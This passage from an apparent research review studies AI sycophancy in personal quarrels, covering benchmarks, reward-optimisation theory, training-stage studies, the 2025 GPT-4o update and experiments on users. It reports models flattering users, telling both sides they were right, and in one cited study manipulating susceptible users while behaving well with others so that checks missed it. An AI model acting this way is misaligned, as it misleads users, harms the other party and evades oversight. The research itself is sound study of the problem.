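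Half of the prompts were in the first person and half described a comparable situation from outside. The models built on the framing they were given in 36% of replies to first-person prompts and 19% of replies to third-person ones. The gap was widest for teachers and students, at 44% and 0%. But the numbers are small, and one author did all the coding. The overall difference is 13 replies against 7, which could be chance. The finding that few replies left the question open is more robust, since it held for all three models and both kinds of prompt. If Ana's assistant leaves Ben's motives open as rarely, it will tend to give her a verdict that her account can't support, whether the verdict favors her or Ben.

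A stricter comparison would keep the facts fixed and ask about the same act each time. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes most of what this requires. Its prompts have a model retell a Reddit post in the third person, keeping every material fact and adding none. A grader then checks whether the two answers assign the same fault for that act, ignoring differences in sympathy, tone and length. This still compares the original poster with an outsider. To test for both-sides endorsement, each party would have to tell the same facts and ask both whether Ben was wrong to be late and whether Ana was wrong to scold him. If the model answered either question differently for Ana and Ben, its answers would contradict each other.

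### The same test with left and right

Companies run a similar test on political questions but score it differently. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making the same kind of request from opposing sides. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an argument in favour of Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two replies together for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Fortune (2025) reported the release in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

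| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Small differences between the models' scores mean little, because some models had their usual system prompt and others had none, and Anthropic found that these prompts can noticeably change the results. The choice of grader mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar task. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite but didn't engage with the request. This affected Llama 4's score the most.

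In ELEPHANT, a model fails if it supports both sides, and in this test it fails if it supports one side better than the other. The two standards are compatible when they apply to different kinds of request. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay knows they are getting one side of the argument, so an assistant that writes essays for both parties hasn't asserted that both are right. But Ana asks what the assistant thinks, and takes its reply as a judgement.

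Some of Anthropic's prompts ask for an opinion, such as whether the model would support a policy. The even-handedness measure could miss contradictions in the answers, because a model that told both conservatives and progressives they were right, with equal thoroughness, would count as even-handed. Anthropic separately measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, which might reveal such one-sidedness. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, which prevents contradictory verdicts by having Claude withhold its verdict.

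Some evidence suggests that models give people on each side the opinion they already hold. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, one of them political. Suppose two users, one on each side, asked the model each question, and it agreed with 75% of the users. It would have to agree with both users in at least half of the pairs, because agreeing with only one user in each pair gives a rate of 50%. Such a model could please most users and still pass a test that checks only whether it treats the two sides equally well.

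## Training studies: does rewarding approval cause the behaviour?

Some assistants usually tell both parties to a quarrel that they are not at fault. Training on approval is the obvious explanation, but a model could also learn the habit from text it imitated before anyone rated its answers. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by analysing optimisation theoretically, examining preference data, and testing models partway through training.

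### When optimisation raises endorsement

Shapira and colleagues derive the effect from the formula for π*. Let g be 1 if a reply endorses the user's verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and let s = 1/β be the strength of optimisation, so that a weak penalty on drift means a high s. Training changes the rate of endorsement by

Cov₀(g, e^(s·r)) / Z

where Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's replies and Z is the average of e^(s·r) over those replies. By the formula for π*, the new rate is the average of g · e^(s·r) divided by Z, and subtracting the old rate leaves this expression. Since Z is positive, endorsement increases exactly when it covaries with the exponentiated reward under the starting model. In other words, endorsing replies must have a higher average e^(s·r) than the rest.

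Take the earlier case, in which the starting model endorses Ana's verdict half the time and endorsement earns one point more than candour. At strength 1, endorsing replies have a weight of about 2.72 and candid replies a weight of 1. Z is then 1.86 and the covariance 0.43, so the rate rises by 0.43 / 1.86, or 23 percentage points. If the same figures hold for Ben and the two replies are independent, the results are:

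| Strength of optimisation | Ana endorsed | Both endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% |

Because the formula uses the exponentiated reward, a few high-scoring replies can matter more than the average score. Suppose every endorsing reply scores 1, nine in ten candid replies score 0, and the tenth is kind and well put enough to score 3. Endorsement has the higher average, and at strength 0.5 its rate rises from 50% to 55%. At strength 2 its rate falls to 15%, because training concentrates on the best-liked candid replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, but a reversal requires users to like some candid replies better than any endorsement.

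In this account, the reward tends to be higher for endorsing replies because raters prefer them. Only comparisons between an endorsing reply and a correcting one can create this gap. Shapira and colleagues stress that the preference depends on the prompt, so raters could favour Ana when they read her account and Ben when they read his. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of an issue wouldn't prevent this.

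Raters might lean this way because a supportive answer seems kinder, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief has its strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They haven't tested this, but it matters here because a thumbs-up always comes from the person who asked.

The experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the replies. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

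The researchers then sampled several replies from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more, endorsement of the user's error became more common on prompts where the reward model tended to score it higher, and less common on the others. This test is partly circular, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the replies, though the sorting used replies from a different model. More direct evidence is that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning on a learned reward than before.

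Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may also have responded more to the encouraging style of the endorsing replies than to the agreement itself. And the questions had known answers, which quarrels rarely have.

### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also ask how to stop optimisation from increasing endorsement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. Their solution subtracts a penalty from the reward of every endorsing reply, equal to

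max{0, (1/s) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting model's endorsing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its other replies. They prove that the resulting policy is closer to the uncorrected one, in KL divergence, than any other policy that meets the condition. In Ana's case m₁ / m₀ is e^s, so the penalty is one point at any strength. This cancels the advantage of endorsement and keeps her rate at 50%.

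The chance that both she and Ben hear an endorsement then stays at 25%, so the correction preserves any tendency to endorse both sides that the starting model already had. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often only imply their views. The penalty is also meant only for prompts where the user's position is false. A developer can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but would have to decide who was at fault for the dinner before knowing which user the model should be penalised for agreeing with.

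### What preference data reward

A 2024 study of preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues looked for subtler behaviour in pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless.

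| | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant but small, and those in the third are not significant. If validation is independent between the two answers in a pair, 38% against 33% means that a validating answer beats a non-validating one about 55% of the time. That corresponds to a reward lead of roughly 0.2 points, which would raise validation from 50% to 55% at strength 1 and to 75% at strength 5. The true lead is probably somewhat larger, because two answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the same difference comes from fewer pairs in which only one answer validates.

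These data concern feelings, directness and framing, so they don't show whether raters reward answers that say the user is in the right. An assistant trained on them could learn to sympathise with both Ana and Ben without telling either that the other was to blame.

Cheng and colleagues also showed that preference training can reduce validation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When people had not validated a user, the preferred answer didn't either. After this training, the share of quarrels in which a small Llama model validated both parties' feelings fell from 64% to 6%. A similar attempt to make the model question users' framing had little effect on ordinary requests for advice.

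### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should show little of it before that training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers release copies from successive stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows.

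The factual test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, with 50% being neutral. The social score averages several ELEPHANT measures of validation, indirectness and framing.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
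| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

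Every score after SFT alone was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion test, came from a final stage that rewards answers whose correctness can be checked automatically.

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on ELEPHANT's paired quarrels at each stage of training. Preference training made OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 endorse both sides more often (from 81% to 88% and from 97.5% to 99.4%, respectively) and SmolLM3 less often (from 71% to 47%). These figures are hard to interpret because Tülu 3 also answered "not at fault" for 99% of the people whom Reddit users had blamed, so it may give that answer to everything, and some of SmolLM3's drop came from answers that contained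 no usable verdict.

However, commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT examples. If people's approval made those models agreeable, a small model could become agreeable by imitating their answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

### How both accounts can hold

The covariance formula describes a change from a starting point, while the stage-by-stage study mostly shows how high that starting point is. If SFT leaves a model endorsing 90% of users, a one-point reward for endorsement at strength 1 raises that only to 96%. Small increases are therefore compatible with a real reward for endorsement. The four decreases are compatible with one only if practical training departed from the idealised solution, and they suggest that the reward favoured other behaviour in those cases.

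The tests also mix different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated them by testing 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. The user either included a claim with the question ("I think the answer is B") or objected after the model had answered. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the question, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected, but every later version gave in more often, starting with supervised fine-tuning.

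Yao and colleagues also distinguish how far a user's claim shifts a model toward the suggested answer from how large a lead the model's original answer had. The model switches only if the shift is at least as large as the lead. Later training multiplied the lead by two to twenty, so a model could switch less often even if the user's claim shifted it just as much. The larger lead gave less protection in conversation. When users replied to a correct answer with "I think the answer is X", the trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same words came before the question.

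By analogy, Ana's account pressures the assistant from the start because it contains her view of Ben. If she objects to a candid reply, she applies the second kind of pressure, which models learn to yield to later in training. Yang and colleagues' factual test combined the two kinds, since half of its challenges came before the question. But Yao and colleagues studied single-letter answers, so their results may not apply to advice about a quarrel.

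Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the data don't reward agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 questions that it first answered correctly. It gave in to users' objections 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet an AI judge found agreement with the user in only 5.9% of the preferred answers in the DPO data and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

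The explanation is which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. DPO pushes the trained model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred writer from the rejected one, apparently including its tendency to give in. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%.

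Removing suspicious examples didn't help, even when Blank and colleagues filtered out 60,000. A developer could therefore read every training pair, find no flattery, and still get an assistant that gives in to Ana when she objects.

This result also weakens one of Yang and colleagues' arguments. They point out that SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training in their models, and that both kinds of data about equally activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. But when Blank and colleagues used only the preferred answers, as examples to imitate, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO. An example can evidently have more influence when training contrasts it with a rejected one, so counting examples understates the effect of preference training.

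The studies agree more about particular models than their conclusions suggest. All three found that giving in to pressure became more common during preference training in the OLMo family and less common in Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues reversed the Tülu 3 result by replacing the answers used in its preference training with ones from the two Qwen models, which more than doubled the rate of giving in compared with SFT. The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on which answers it contrasts.

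### From open models to live ratings

None of this directly tests training on per-user satisfaction. GPT models chose the preferred answers in Tülu 3's data and in about half of OLMo 3's. Most of OLMo 3's other labels depended only on which Qwen model wrote the answer. SmolLM3's preference data draw on the same Tülu collection and the same pair of Qwen models. The stage-by-stage study is therefore good evidence that small models can become sycophantic without being trained on their own users' approval, but it provides little evidence about what happens when Ana's thumbs-up becomes part of the reward.

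When ratings come from live users, the rater has a stake in the answer, and the system can learn what pleases particular kinds of people. Marcus Williams and colleagues explored the second possibility in 2024 by training models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users while behaving acceptably with others, so checks on typical users could miss the manipulation. We can't tell from simulated users how common this would be among real ones, but the result is consistent with training on an objective that scores each conversation separately.

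In their experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues randomly assigned real users to versions of the model, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The rise in hearts therefore shows that training on approval increased approval. When they compared the responses by hand, they found mainly a change in the model's personality, apart from the needless goodbyes. They didn't report whether the model endorsed its users' verdicts more often.

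The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case from a widely used product. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and found that it was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It then withdrew the update.

Besides the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the update included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy, because it can favour agreeable answers. This diagnosis is informed, since OpenAI could inspect the training, but the company hasn't published a comparison with the thumbs data removed, so we don't know how much that feedback contributed.

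The episode gives clearer evidence about testing. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Those user trials used measures such as thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers and usage. A model that pleases people too much can look like an improvement on these measures. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time, but the company has said it is adding one.

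OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Ana's long-term satisfaction would still not take Ben into account. When OpenAI later released GPT-5, it claimed the model minimised sycophancy. GPT-5 told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault less often than GPT-4o did, but in Cheng and colleagues' tests it left users' questionable assumptions unchallenged in 95% of cases, the highest rate of the eleven models.

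## Experiments on people who receive validation

Suppose Ana's assistant tells her that she did nothing wrong. The effect on Ben depends on what she does next, especially whether she still apologises for the scolding. The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Myra Cheng, who also led the work on ELEPHANT, and five colleagues audited 11 models and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

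### How often models approve of what people did

The audit measured how often a model explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the forum judged at fault | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

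The 87% is inferred by adding 48 percentage points to the human rate of 39%. The published text says that models endorsed users' actions "48% higher" than people did, and the accompanying graph shows this as a difference from the human rate. The 0% is by design because the researchers chose posts where the forum had sided against the writer.

The rates for the first and third sets cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% is based on about three in ten of its replies. The averages differ slightly in the 2025 preprint, where models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did overall (49% in *Science*) and 47% more on requests for advice (48% in *Science*).

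### Approval against disapproval

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The forum had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had cleared the writer. Participants read a reply that either approved of the writer's conduct or sided with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. In the first experiment, the tone of the reply was either warm and informal or machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply.

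In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other.

The table shows how people who met with approval differed from people who met with disapproval, in points on the seven-point scale.

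| Experiment | People | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (+62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +1.53 (+43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (+25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The second experiment is new in the published version, while the preprint reported the other two, with 1,604 people and the same results. Effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. The messages to the other person come closest to measuring behaviour. In these, 75% of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

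None of the experiments had a neutral group, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore compare approval only with condemnation, and some of the difference may come from condemnation making people more contrite. Condemnation also differs from candour, because a candid answer would tell Ana her share of the fault and could mention Ben's, whereas the disapproving chatbot had to find fault with whatever she described. Some people in the live chat may have been in the right, and so had less reason to apologise.

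Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare sycophantic AI with a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking are not the same as willingness to apologise, but the result is a reason not to attribute the whole effect in the *Science* experiments to validation.

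Neither the tone of the reply nor the belief that a person had written it significantly affected conviction or willingness to repair. Tone had only a slight effect on how moral people thought the AI was, though the preprint also reported an effect on their readiness to use it again. If these findings hold more generally, an assistant could give Ana a candid answer in a kind tone without making her less willing to apologise.

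Participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the approving AI more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. The reply a user would reward is therefore also the one that leaves them less willing to make amends, as in the payoff table, where validating Ana's verdict pleases her but leaves Ben worse off. But the comparison favored the approving AI, since the other AI told participants that their conduct was morally unacceptable, which few people enjoy hearing.

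### When people know that the assistant flatters

An assistant's approval should barely raise people's confidence if they know that it approves of nearly everyone. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning has this effect. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with the same approving version of GPT-4o. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner said that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's added a warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

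The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their readiness to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People's conviction that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, and their willingness to repair hardly changed. None of the changes in conviction or willingness was statistically significant. A small benefit remains possible, because three of the four confidence intervals for the explicit warnings include benefits larger than 0.15, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth caring about.

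People felt just as understood with a warning as without one, so Ana might distrust the assistant a little and still believe she was right. The warnings also gave no numbers, so she couldn't tell from "may agree" whether the assistant approves of half its users or nearly all of them. She would need to know that to discount its verdict properly.

### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation can't show how taking every quarrel to the same agreeable adviser affects someone. In their study of human contact, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship.

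At the end, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They spent as much time with others as before. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic AI. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

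The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. But it is relevant to the payoff table, which values a favourable verdict at one point for Ana. If regular validation makes her time with other people less satisfying, the verdict is worth less to her than her ratings suggest. Its value could be negative, in which case she and Ben would not face a dilemma.

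In another of the team's experiments, with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI made participants feel less need to discuss the matter with someone close to them. They also expected that making that person understand would take more effort. For Ana, this could mean skipping a talk with a friend who would have defended Ben.

### Do people want flattery?

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three AIs without labels, 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A clear majority among three options is good evidence that people preferred the sycophantic AI, but they may not have preferred it for its flattering verdicts. The researchers had removed validating language from the neutral AI's replies,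 which probably made them less sympathetic as well as less agreeable.

Naveed and Fain also tested their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini (the default, an accuracy-first one and two sycophantic ones) on people. Each of 200 participants used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. After statistical adjustment, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points less respectful than the default, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

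The most sycophantic version had told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault far more often than the default had, yet users did not rate it detectably higher. Training on ratings like these would discourage making the default more accurate but give little reason to make it more flattering. The ratings therefore support a narrower claim than that users want flattery, namely that they mark an assistant down for contradicting them.

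Even this is uncertain, because average satisfaction with the default was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a gain of a quarter of a point. Naveed and Fain also point out that they didn't vary agreement and tone separately, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement. A policy discussion also involves a person's self-image much less than a quarrel with a flatmate does.

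Other research suggests that people can welcome some forms of disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who read advice on dilemmas favoured an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended a different decision from the one those values seemed to support. For example, an assistant could tell Ana that shouting at Ben in front of her parents had worked against her wish for them to feel welcome.

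What people say they want also differs from what they reward. In the survey for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, more than any other quality, and 18% objected to AI that is biased or influences users' opinions. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) quotes someone who wonders whether they are in the wrong and says "what I really want is an objective answer". For some people, the preference depends on the occasion. One interviewee in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted validation when venting, but a more neutral view when a decision called for objective input.

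These wishes don't protect people from flattery, because people may not recognise it. Participants in the *Science* experiments called the approving and disapproving AIs "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Someone who asks for an honest opinion and hears that they were right may sincerely give the answer a thumbs-up for honesty.

### The person on the other side

All of these experiments measured the person who talked to the AI, mostly by asking about their intentions a few minutes later. The messages in the vignette experiments went to imaginary people. The live chat involved real past conflicts, but nobody contacted the other party. No published experiment appears to have given both parties to a dispute private validation and then followed them both.

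Studies of pairs usually give both people a shared tool. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes couples who used one chatbot together and often saw it as a neutral facilitator. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) tested an AI that suggests wording while couples argue, including during four weeks of real-life conflicts. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the seller was a person but the buyer was an AI.

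The closest match to Ana and Ben's case is an interview remark. In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who had used AI after a text-message argument with a partner. One said that her partner's AI, which had heard only his account, "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". She warned that when partners consult AI separately, two AIs analyse the conflict instead of two people understanding each other. The researchers then built a tool for reviewing an argument together and tried it with ten couples, without a comparison group.

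Journalists have mostly heard from the partner who was not using the chatbot. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key part in ending a long relationship. In a recording Dupré obtained, a woman questions ChatGPT aloud while driving with two children in the back, and it criticises her wife for asking not to argue in front of the children. The wife said this happened regularly. Another woman said her husband quoted ChatGPT's support against their couples' counsellor and then refused to go back. In a milder case, described in a letter in The Irish Times' *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), the husband now feels "fully heard" while his wife feels "very judged by AI".

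These accounts show that validating one person can hurt the other, which the experiments could not show. They can't show how often this happens, because the people in them came forward with a grievance. Dupré also acknowledges that some of the relationships may really have been bad, in which case the chatbot's advice may have been sound. Users sometimes describe the same behaviour without complaint. When describing how he prepares to confront someone, a young man quoted in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) said "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident", and he would offer to let the other person ask it too.

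The cost of overconfidence on both sides is easier to calculate in legal disputes. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* say that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to resolve. Suppose a claimant and a defendant are fighting over $100,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. If both put the claimant's chances at 50%, the claimant expects to net $40,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $60,000, so both would prefer any settlement between those figures. If each side's assistant instead persuades its user that their own chances are 70%, the claimant will accept no less than $60,000, the defendant will offer no more than $40,000, and they will spend $20,000 between them on a trial they could have avoided. This would be collectively self-defeating, but the lawyers' reports don't establish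 that both sides had used AI, or that it had flattered them. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports a case in which both sides did use it, though for arguing in court.

Surveys leave the same gap. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. More Americans said they hurt than said they help. No large survey seems to have asked whether people want an assistant to weigh the other side of a quarrel. It would be worth asking this about both the respondent's own assistant and the assistant of the person they have quarrelled with. People who want their own assistant to be loyal and the other person's to be candid have the preferences that create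 the dilemma in the payoff table.

### An experiment with both people

To test this directly, researchers would recruit pairs who live or work together and have recently quarrelled. Each person would describe the quarrel to an assistant in private. The researchers would randomly assign each pair to one row of the payoff table: both are told they were right, both get a candid answer, or one is told they were right and the other gets a candid answer. Every reply should acknowledge the user's feelings equally warmly, so that only the verdict differs. Other pairs should use no assistant, to show whether either kind of reply is better than none.

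Each person would rate the reply that evening. A month later, the researchers would ask each person whether they still endorsed the reply, how the relationship was going, and whether the other person had apologised. Ben would report on Ana's apology because people may remember their own apologies as more generous than they were.

The design would measure the two numbers that the payoff table had to assume. The first is how much a favourable verdict benefits its recipient, which can be measured by comparing people who got different kinds of reply but whose partners got the same kind. The second is how much a person benefits when their partner gets a candid answer, which can be measured by comparing people who got the same kind of reply but whose partners got different kinds. If both numbers are positive and the second is larger, private validation is collectively self-defeating for these pairs.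 The results would also show whether one apology tends to bring another, in which case candour might benefit its recipient even if their partner doesn't get it.

The experiment would need roughly 400 pairs in which both people were told they were right and 400 in which both got candid answers. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction after three weeks. A later version could vary the strength of validation, as *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) does with five levels for conflicts at work and in private life.

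This experiment also poses an ethical problem. In the live chat study, the researchers told participants immediately afterwards that the AI's stance had been assigned in advance and was not a real judgement. Doing so here would end the experiment, but waiting would let participants take a slanted verdict home to someone they live with. Researchers could limit the harm by choosing minor quarrels and by comparing assistants that people already use, which differ considerably in how often they tell both sides they were not at fault.

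## The impartial spectator as a standard, and tests of it

The experiments on people compared approval with condemnation, and a good adviser would give Ana neither. To decide what training should reward instead, a developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on Ana's rating. Philosophers have long used one called the impartial spectator, an imagined judge who understands every party's position and favours none.

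### Smith's third person and Hume's general point of view

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith starts from the problem that people see their own interests from too close. From his desk, a huge landscape looks no larger than the window, and he can compare their sizes only by imagining himself about equally far from both. Similarly, a small loss of our own seems bigger than someone else's large loss. To compare the two fairly, we need "the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either side.

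This spectator judges with sympathy, approving of what someone did if they can imagine themselves in that person's place and share the motives behind it. To judge Ana, they would imagine making excuses to her parents for two hours and ask whether they would have scolded Ben too. Then they would imagine Ben's evening, including the train that broke down.

Smith also explains why Ana might want such a judge for her own sake. He separates the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it. A man who bribes all the judges may win his lawsuit, but he can't be sure from the ruling that he was in the right, and if he had wanted only that assurance, he wouldn't have bribed them. Users don't intend a thumbs-up as a bribe, but if an assistant has learned to clear people because they reward it for doing so, its verdict gives Ana little assurance either. Smith thought moral judgement was most at risk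 when "the indulgent and partial spectator is at hand" and the impartial one is far away, a situation much like a private chat after a quarrel.

David Hume argues in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that if each of us judged people only as they appear from our own position, we would run into "continual contradictions" and could hardly talk to one another on reasonable terms. So we take a general point of view and judge people by their effect on those who have dealings with them, who in Ana's case include Ben and her parents. An assistant that takes Ana's position when talking to her and Ben's when talking to him brings back the contradictions that the general point of view was meant to prevent, and it also contradicts itself.

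Hume thinks we correct our moral language to fit an impartial standard even when our feelings don't change. A diligent servant may inspire more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, yet we don't call the servant the better man. By the same reasoning, an assistant could show more sympathy to whoever is talking to it, provided that it used words like "at fault" by the same standard for both people in the conflict.

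### How much the observer has to know

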